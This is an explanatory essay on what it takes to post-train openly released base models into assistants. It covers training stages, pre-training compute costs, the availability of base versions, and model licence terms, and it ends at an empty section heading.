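# Aligning openly released base models: what it takes and who can do it

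## What is a base model, and what remains to be done after its release?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, which is usually the expensive part, and then on far less material to make it an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A base model is one that has been through only the first phase. Several companies and research institutes publish base models that anyone can download and try to take through the second phase themselves. How widely control over the behaviour of AI systems can spread depends partly on how much of that behaviour the second phase can determine, and on who has the means to carry it out.

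### Predicting text and answering questions

A language model reads text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. For every position in a text it assigns a probability to each token that might follow. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) so that the token which really did follow becomes more probable. Written out, training on a text of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ minimises

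−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions *t*. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at each step. Generation uses the same machinery. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains it, the model adds a token, takes the lengthened text as its new input and predicts again.

This objective treats a question like any other text. On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may more questions if the page is an exam paper. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, gives the name George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the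 calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences, then stops.

The base model had clearly learned the fact, but it did not reliably treat the prompt as a request and stop once it had answered. Users can partly make up for this by writing the prompt so that the desired answer is the most likely continuation, for instance by putting worked examples before the question. Türkoğlu reports that such examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 64.3% to 71.2% on a trivia test without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says GPT-3 "can be coaxed" into performing tasks with carefully engineered prompts. By then, however, the company had replaced it as the default in its paid service with InstructGPT, a version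 trained to do what users ask.

### The stages, with Olmo 3 as the example

Most developers publish only parts of the process they use to turn raw text into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pre-training comes first and gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion more carefully chosen tokens, and strengthens particular skills before anyone tries to make an assistant. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A short final stage of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model can take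 in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000, and produced Olmo 3 Base.

Everything after that is post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns the form of an answer. Olmo 3 Think, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, was trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to shift the model towards the better one. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on these pairs, whereas the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer.

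In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own attempts and is rewarded for those that pass a check. This mainly improves performance on tasks with a definite right answer. In Olmo 3, a program compares a mathematical result with the reference answer, runs code against test cases, or tests whether a reply followed the constraints in the prompt. A program can't check open-ended conversation this way, so another language model scores those replies between 0 and 1.

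The team made three kinds of model from one base, without a second pre-training run. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Instruct replies directly and briefly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without the fine-tuning stages.

The line between base model and assistant is less clear than this sequence suggests. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models for reasoning, defines base models as those without any post-training and treats mid-training as a late part of pre-training, on unlabelled text. But *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and that its data often include text formatted as instructions. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, for example, about 6% of tokens were instructions with answers and about 8% were worked reasoning, most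 of it written by other models, according to figures from Ettinger and colleagues. But the team removed the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, after a trial in which the base model began to produce those markers itself. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0 in that trial, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers.

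Some developers go much further at this stage. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next received hundreds of billions of tokens of mid-training on long records like those software agents produce. Someone who downloads a "base model" in 2026 may therefore get one that its developer has already pushed some way towards a particular kind of assistant.

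### Alignment and capability

Türkoğlu defines alignment as shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. Here the word has a similar, practical meaning, which is making a model's behaviour follow chosen instructions, preferences and limits, regardless of who chooses them or whether they choose well. A company that tunes a model to discuss only its products has aligned it in this sense, as has a ministry that tunes one to avoid certain political subjects.

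Capability, by contrast, is what a model can do at all, such as solve an equation, write a working program or recall a date. People can prefer a model that is much less capable than another. In OpenAI's original study of InstructGPT, as Türkoğlu recounts it, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The small model did not know more than GPT-3, but it was better at giving people what they had asked for. The raters' preference did not guarantee good conduct in general, since the tuned models wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked them to be respectful.

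The evidence suggests that post-training changes a model's capability as well as its alignment, so a downstream developer (anyone who further trains a model that another organisation pre-trained) can affect both. OpenAI found that preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Later recipes have mostly raised capability. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average across popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid essentially only the post-training. Ettinger and colleagues even treat preference tuning as a way to add skill. On a trial version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised the average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training the model to imitate the preferred responses lowered the score to 64.5.

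Their scores for the directly answering 32-billion model show both things shifting as it passes through the three stages.

| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Exact instruction-following (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
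| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Mathematics scores improve sevenfold. Safety falls by about three points with preference tuning and barely recovers, while chat quality rises sharply and then drops by ten points. A three-point drop on one set of tests is weak evidence, but the comparison with the reasoning model, Think, is stronger. Think starts from the same 32-billion-parameter base as Instruct, yet its safety score after supervised fine-tuning was only 64.8, against 92.1 for Instruct, so the 27-point gap arose entirely after pre-training. When the team later extended Think's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts for that stage covered mathematics, code, exact instructions and general chat, with no category for safety. A downstream developer can therefore change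 a model's behavior substantially, even without intending to.

### What a release contains

Models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them over the internet. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts these with two kinds of open release. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Lambert lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as examples. A fully open model, for which Lambert uses the older term "open source", also comes with its training data and code, as Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM do. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Licences add their own conditions.

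Changing a model's behaviour requires its weights, and the data and code help developers understand what they have changed. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does inside language models, included Olmo and the Apertus models because their training data are known. For some of these models, the developers had also published the weights after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could track the changes between stages. Developers who cannot inspect the training data may credit their own work for skills the model already had. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on open-weight models in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards worked as well as with correct ones, possibly because the undisclosed mid-training data already contained the test questions.

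The work that remains after release also depends on which weights the developer publishes. Alibaba released a base version of its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but Ettinger and colleagues note that it released none for the 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone who wants to reshape the larger model has to start with an assistant that Alibaba has already tuned and build on the company's choices.

### The claim that alignment can be done downstream

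The case for open base models as a way of spreading control over AI behaviour runs in three steps.

1. A few organisations pay for pre-training, and they pay once for each model.
2. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so any number of people can start from them.
3. Decisions about how the model behaves can therefore pass to whoever downloads it.

The first two steps leave little to dispute. Even for Olmo 3, a modest model by the standards of the largest companies, training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 of the 56 days that the team needed to reach its first reasoning model, and nobody who downloads the base has to repeat those 47 days. The third step is more difficult. Turning the downloaded file into an assistant with chosen habits also takes examples, computing time, people who know the methods and a way to check whether the result is what they wanted.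 The Allen Institute for AI had all of these and still relied on other developers' models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 generated much of the reasoning that Olmo 3 Think was trained to imitate. A model used in this way is called a teacher model, and its habits can pass to the model trained on its answers. The third step also applies to everyone who downloads the base, so if one group can tune it to refuse a certain request, another can tune the same weights to comply.

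Alibaba argues in *Why Open Weight?* that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters is costly and that "most small organizations and individual developers cannot afford this investment alone". It says that paying for the training and publishing the weights makes advanced AI available to others at a fraction of the original cost, and lets them fine-tune the models for their own tasks on sensitive data that never leaves their premises.

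Alibaba has a commercial interest because it runs a cloud business, and in the same statement it explains that its most capable models are available only through its own tools and that cloud service. Its account of the economics may still be right, since the first two steps do not depend on its motives. But the statement covers access and cost in much more detail than whether small organisations can make a model behave well once they have it. Alibaba gives safety as its reason for holding back the best models. On its own service, it can monitor use in real time, enforce rules and respond quickly to new threats. When it publishes weights, it loses those controls over the copies that others run, and the work is left to whoever runs each copy, who may not do it.

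## Why can so few developers afford pre-training?

Alibaba argues that small organisations cannot pay for a large model. This is easiest to check with a model like Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its size, data and computing time. Renting the chips to train the 32-billion-parameter version costs about $2.75 million, which is a lot for a university department but affordable for many companies. The larger obstacles are the spending that comes before such a run and how quickly the cost rises with model size.

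### The cost of one training run

Two numbers largely determine how much computation pre-training takes: the number of parameters in the model, *N*, and the number of tokens it trains on, *D*. The usual estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer uses two operations per parameter, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a running total. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts.

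Olmo 3 32B went through 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pre-training stage, so the estimate is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.

The team trained it on H100s, Nvidia chips with a theoretical top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips wait for data from memory and other chips, and hardware fails. At 30% of that speed, one H100 completes about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the run needs about 990,000 H100-hours, or 113 years on a single chip, and costs about $2 million at $2 an hour.

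The measured figure is close to this. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 1,050,287 GPU-hours for the same stage (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). According to Ettinger and colleagues, the training software at full speed reached 41% of the theoretical maximum and processed 1,960 tokens a second on each chip. At that pace the run would have taken only about 780,000 GPU-hours, but crashes, restarts and other engineering problems lowered the average speed. A developer who had booked only 780,000 GPU-hours would have run out of time with about a quarter of the tokens left to process.

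The $2.75 million pays for a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the 56 days it took to get to the first reasoning model, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. This covers mid-training and post-training as well as pre-training.

Using fewer chips for longer would not make the run much cheaper. On 64 H100s, pre-training alone would take about 21 months, and by then other developers would probably have released better models for free. The chips also have to combine their results after every batch of text, so they need fast connections, and a developer can't easily use spare machines in different places.

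Costs climb steeply because developers tend to increase parameters and tokens together. By the formula, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, takes a hundred times the computation.

### Costs outside the final run

The best-known price for a training run is probably the $5.576 million for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3. Ettinger and colleagues cite it as typical of how developers report costs, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by a market rental price. This method leaves out salaries, payments for data and chip purchases, and it includes experiments only if the developer adds their hours. A company developing a comparable model from scratch would therefore need much more money.

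The Olmo 3 figure has the same limits. The team had worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it quickly to the large one, so the 56 days include almost no research. Morrison and colleagues found that the whole Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs account for only 1.49 million. The other 82% went to development, meaning trials of different data and settings, tests of single design choices, and runs that failed. Development took 97.5% of the hours in mid-training and the search for a good data mixture, and 68.5% even in pre-training, where the final runs are very large.

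At the same $2 an hour, 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million, six times the headline figure. The larger figure covers two model sizes and several variants, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the team needed the earlier trials to train the 32-billion-parameter model in one quick attempt. It also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer with a different kind of chip, to generate and filter training data.

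Commercial developers appear to divide their spending in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The Chinese companies disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used their organisation's earlier estimate for 2024. They estimated the cost of training the released models by converting operations into chip-hours and chip-hours into dollars, as above. They assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of top speed during pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent.

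Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For OpenAI, that was roughly $500 million out of $5 billion in one year.

These percentages are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The rest of the money also paid for basic research and for models that were never released, so not all of it was a cost of the released ones. Still, Olmo 3's final runs took 18% of its GPU-hours, which is within the same range, and Morrison and colleagues got that number from measured chip use, so it doesn't depend on price estimates.

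### The largest models

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard historical study of what the most expensive models cost to train. It covers 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most computation-heavy at its release. For each model, the study estimates the price of the chips, servers and network, then counts only the value this hardware lost during the training run, assuming it loses about 28% in a year, plus the electricity. On this measure, GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Costs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

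Repeating the estimate with cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average, but the growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5-fold a year. The growth trend is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model.

Cottier and colleagues calculated that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. Their data stop in 2023, and later estimates show costs rising faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group where most of them worked, gives a 3.5-fold yearly increase. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by only 49% a year since 2023. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from the same $40 million for GPT-4, they would reach $1 billion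 in late 2025, more than a year earlier than the original forecast. This date is also an extrapolation, since companies seldom publish what they paid.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the share they counted toward the training run. The owner can reuse the chips to train the next model or serve customers, so the lower figure is the fairer measure of what one model costs, but someone still has to pay the $800 million up front. A developer can avoid this by renting, if a cloud company has a large enough cluster free at the right time.

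Staff are also a large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of it, including their equity, while electricity accounted for 2% to 6%. They assumed median pay of $330,000 a year. At that rate, ten people cost more in a year than the rented chips for Olmo 3's 56 days. The Olmo 3 paper has more than 60 authors, though many will have spent only part of their time on it. By Epoch AI's figures, staff at MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 cost between a third and two fifths as much as R&D compute.

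Cottier and colleagues probably underestimated how much computation goes into experiments. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final training run. For Olmo 3, the multiple was 5.6. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that total spending is 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs, although the total includes research that did not lead to any particular model.

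### Arcee's $20 million

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, specialised in adapting other organisations' models before it decided to pre-train its own. Its largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, over twelve times as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports a 33-day training run on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and a cost of about $20 million.

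The model's design kept the computation down. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large as a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to separate sub-networks and only a few of these process any given token. About 13 billion parameters are active for each token, and only these count as *N* in the estimate. Training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.33 × 10²⁴ operations, only a quarter more than Olmo 3 32B required.

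The $20 million covered more than those 33 days. According to Arcee's own account, published by the newsletter Interconnects, it paid for four models over six months, including salaries, data, storage and operations as well as compute. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, also describes it as the cost of the company's entire 2025 line-up. The arithmetic supports this. The 33-day run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so if it alone had cost $20 million, Arcee would have paid more than $12 an hour for each chip. The B300 is newer and more expensive than the chips in Denain and Wu's study, but that would be at least four times the top of their price range.

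The reports also differ on how much of its money Arcee spent. The Decoder puts it at about half of the venture capital the company had raised. Dina, citing *Fortune*, writes that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it made the decision and spent 65% to 70% of its capital. Both can be true, because 65% to 70% of $30 million is about $20 million and the company had already spent some of what it raised. The second figure gives a better idea of the risk to Arcee, whose chief executive, Mark McQuade, told *Fortune* that he "bet the company on it".

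Arcee's bet on Trinity Large could have failed for technical reasons. In early attempts to train the model, some of its sub-networks stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. According to The Decoder, the team introduced six remedies at once because it had no time to try them separately. They worked, and the rest of the run was stable, but the later tuning was shorter than planned because time on the cluster was limited. "We don't have infinite retries," Arcee wrote. A company with ten times the budget could have stopped, tested each remedy and started again.

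Arcee also relied on specialists. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, and Prime Intellect managed the clusters. In September 2026 investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion, so the gamble paid off. Arcee's success shows that a small company can pre-train a model, but we can infer little about the odds from it, since start-ups that spend most of their money on a failed run seldom make the news.

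### Falling prices and public money

The largest training runs are becoming more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling, partly because chips are improving. If their performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the computation that cost $2.75 million for Olmo 3 will cost about $560,000 four years later.

Training methods improve too. Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about one sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, that is roughly one sixth of the computation. However, the comparison leaves out what Olmo 3 Think gained from its teacher models.

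Newcomers can also save on experiments. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from others could get the same result for a fraction of the cost. Their evidence is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that borrows ideas, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Another group could in principle use Olmo 3's published recipe to skip much of the 82% that went on development. But the saving only matters to a group that wants a different model, since anyone who wants the same one can download it, and changing the language, data or design brings back some of the experiments.

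Several groups without a commercial product have decided that training their own model is worth the money. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and Marin from a project at Stanford University. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with European Union funding, was formed to build open models for Europe's languages. A free model from Alibaba or Meta may not be enough for such groups, because they want to choose the model's languages and know exactly what text it was trained on.

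The results vary a good deal. The table compares several base models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the Olmo team's own tests. K2-V2 is a fully open model from the research project LLM360.

| Base model | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
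| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |

The Olmo team chose these tests while developing Olmo, so they may favour its own model. Even so, K2-V2 beats Qwen 2.5 at mathematics, and Marin is only about six points behind it on science. Apertus trails further, despite having more than twice as many parameters as Qwen, so public money and a large model do not guarantee a competitive result. Non-profit developers can train useful base models, but since Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, this evidence suggests they are some way behind the best models that companies now give away.

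### Who can pay for which scale

The table applies the same estimate, at 30% of top speed and $2 an hour, to runs of very different sizes. The first row is the largest size the Olmo team used for its small-scale trials. The last row is a threshold that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Pre-training run | Operations | H100-hours | Chip rental |
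|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 560 | $1,100 |
| Olmo 3 7B, 5.9 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 230,000 | $470,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 990,000 | $2 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 94 million | $190 million |

A student with a small grant can afford the first row, but the resulting model will be good for research and of little use as an assistant. A university with a large grant or a medium-sized company could pay for a 7-billion-parameter model if it can reuse most of the recipe from a published project.

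At around 10²⁴ operations, the rental price is misleading. Olmo 3's total computing time would cost nearly $17 million before salaries, and Arcee spent about $20 million on everything. The two sums cover different things, but both suggest that producing a competitive model of this class costs about $20 million, perhaps more. National computing centres, well-funded institutes and a few start-ups can afford that, but most small companies, charities, city governments and university laboratories cannot. Arcee had to risk about two thirds of its money to do it.

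Nearly all of these groups could not afford the last row either. If the final run accounts for 10% to 23% of the computing budget, $190 million implies a total of between $0.8 billion and $2 billion. Newer chips will lower that cost, but the leading developers are also spending more. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute spending for 2025 at $4.1 billion. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If all of that capacity could be used for one job at the same efficiency, the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B would take about 40 minutes.

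## Which base models can be downloaded, and on what terms?

A group that cannot spend $20 million on its own model has to start from one that someone else has published. Plenty of models are available to download in late 2026, but many are finished assistants. Several large developers publish the assistant but not the base model it was built from.

The table covers some of the best-known model families. Its information comes from the developers' pages, Lambert's overview of licences, and the European Open Source AI Index, a database whose editors try to name the base model behind each open model.

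| Model | Base version | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus | Yes | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Trinity Large | Yes, at two stages of training | Not published | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes, in both sizes | Not published | MIT |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | Not published | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | Not published | Google's own (Apache 2.0 from Gemma 4) |
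| Llama 4 | Yes | Not published | Meta's own |
| Qwen 3 and 3.5 | Some sizes only | Not published | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | None listed | Not published | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | None listed | Not published | Moonshot's own |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | Not published | Apache 2.0 |

Only Olmo and Apertus, both from non-commercial groups, come with their training text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Companies' descriptions of their training data can be very general. DeepSeek (2026) says that V4's pre-training text came from public information on the internet and data licensed from other companies. Anyone who tunes V4 has to work out from its behaviour what that text contained.

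### The missing base models

Alibaba did not release a base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. *Kimi K2*, Unsloth's republished copy of Moonshot AI's description of its own model, notes that Alibaba had not released one for its largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, either. Alibaba again left out some base versions with Qwen 3.5, which came in many sizes, "some of them even with base models", according to Interconnects.

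Moonshot has since stopped releasing base versions too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), the download page for its trillion-parameter model, includes a base version from July 2025. The page for the next model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, offers only the finished model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also offers only the finished model. It describes the company's July 2026 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in detail but doesn't mention a base version.

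Size alone doesn't prevent a release, since DeepSeek released the base version of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, along with the assistant. We can only guess why other companies withhold their large base models. They may worry about safety, because a base model has not been trained to refuse requests, or they may want to keep rivals from building competing assistants on their most expensive work. The European index lists one such rival, DeepCogito, which built its Cogito models from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

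Withholding a base model also disappoints few people. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 2.97 million downloads when its base version had 11,400, a ratio of about 260 to 1. For the smaller V4-Flash, the ratio was about 145 to 1. Download counts are a poor measure of serious use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but a gap this large suggests that most users want a model that already works as an assistant.

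### "Base" as a matter of degree

Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. When they compared candidate data mixtures, they tested the resulting models both as base models and after post-training. This helps a developer who wants a reasoning assistant like theirs, but is less welcome to someone who wants to know what a model learns from ordinary text or to teach it a different way of reasoning.

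Arcee, the start-up that spent most of its money on pre-training, is unusual in offering a choice. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most base releases "have some instruction data baked in". Arcee gives no count to support this, and it had a commercial interest in distinguishing its product from competitors' models. But the description does fit Olmo 3 and the coding models with long mid-training on software agents' records.

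Arcee AI published versions of Trinity Large from three stages of training. The first, TrueBase, is the model after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before Arcee began to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles, and they often save their best data for this phase. The second, *Trinity-Large-Base*, is the model after all 17 trillion tokens, including that final phase and training on longer documents. The third, Preview, is an assistant with light post-training.

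Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* reports that the earliest version solved 80% of a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt contained eight worked examples, and scored 78% on a broad test of knowledge. A model can therefore do a good deal without any instruction data if the prompt shows it the form of an answer. However, TrueBase was not trained on the last 7 trillion tokens, handles only about 8,000 tokens of text at once, and, according to Arcee, takes substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune.

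Even TrueBase was probably trained on a lot of text generated by other models. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, and only 7 trillion tokens of training came after TrueBase. If Arcee used all of the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it went into training TrueBase. Much of the synthetic text was rephrased web pages, code and mathematics, so it may not have looked like conversations with an assistant, but it could still have passed on some tendencies of the models that generated it.

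### Starting from a finished assistant

Some downstream developers build on a finished assistant because there is no base version. Others choose to because the model already follows instructions, so they can concentrate on what they want to add. The European index gives several examples. Nvidia built Llama Nemotron on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had tuned as an assistant. Yuan Shi Technology built XBai-04 on Qwen3-32B, for which it had no base version.

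The developer then inherits the earlier company's decisions and has to train against the ones it dislikes. Kimi K3, for example, always writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can adjust the reasoning effort but cannot switch reasoning off. Someone who wants brief, direct replies from K3 has to undo behaviour that Moonshot devoted much of its post-training to, whereas the Olmo team could make both a reasoning model and a direct one from the same base. The developer also inherits Moonshot's decision to train K3, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, to work with parameters stored in a compact four-bit format.

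Other inherited changes are harder to notice. *Represented but misread* compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the two groups of texts apart well, so the models had the relevant information. But they used it poorly in their own answers, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the score for these answers by an average of 0.34, on a scale where zero means guessing.

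*Represented but misread* found the opposite on a second question, whether statements containing a negation were true. Several base models answered badly even though their internal states held the right answer, and post-training fixed this. So post-training doesn't only make a model worse, and a developer who starts from an assistant model may gain as much as they lose. But without the base version for comparison, it's hard to tell which weaknesses came from pre-training and which from someone else's tuning.

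Hidden data also make it harder for developers to judge their own work, as the experiments with meaningless rewards suggest. Ettinger and colleagues cite other experiments in which correcting the prompt format improved scores more than the reinforcement learning did. Because they had all of Olmo 3's earlier training data, they could remove material that overlapped with it from their reinforcement-learning prompts, to make later gains easier to interpret.

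### What the licences allow

Model weights come with a licence, whose terms users accept by using the weights. A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. It also lets them keep their own tuned version secret. According to Lambert, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Both licences were written for software, so in 2025 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers weights, data and code together.

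Other developers write their own terms, and the strictest of these mainly concern large businesses. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence, with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The terms for K3, quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, are much stricter. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have a total revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months.

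The clause counts a company's whole revenue, not just revenue from K3, so a large cloud provider passes the threshold even if it has no K3 customers. It also covers "derivative works", which presumably include fine-tuned versions. A hospital should be free to tune K3 for its own staff, because it is not selling access to a model. But if it pays a cloud company to run the tuned model, the cloud company may need Moonshot's permission. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 despite the clause. They offered it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts, and most charged the same price as Moonshot.

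Lambert lists similar thresholds for Meta's Muse Spark Open and for MiniMax M3, also at $20 million. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license only two months earlier.

Branding rules and acceptable-use policies can also affect small developers. Llama 4's licence requires developers to display "Built with Llama" and to include "Llama" in the names of derived models, though Lambert says that such branding rules "largely have never stuck". Meta, MiniMax and, until Gemma 4, Google also attach acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain applications. In its terms for the earlier Gemma models, Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, which would be difficult once a model has been downloaded to someone else's computer.

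Courts have not yet ruled on many of these terms, so a careful organisation may prefer a permissive licence even if no threshold applies to it. Sirovatka and colleagues argue that businesses often need clear answers about data, licensing and jurisdiction before they adopt a model, and that this favours weights they can own and run themselves. Arcee sells models to such businesses, so it has an interest in the argument. Arcee has not published its own data, so it only partly answers the question about data. A permissive licence also does not remove the legal duties that some modifiers have.

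### Who may learn from which model

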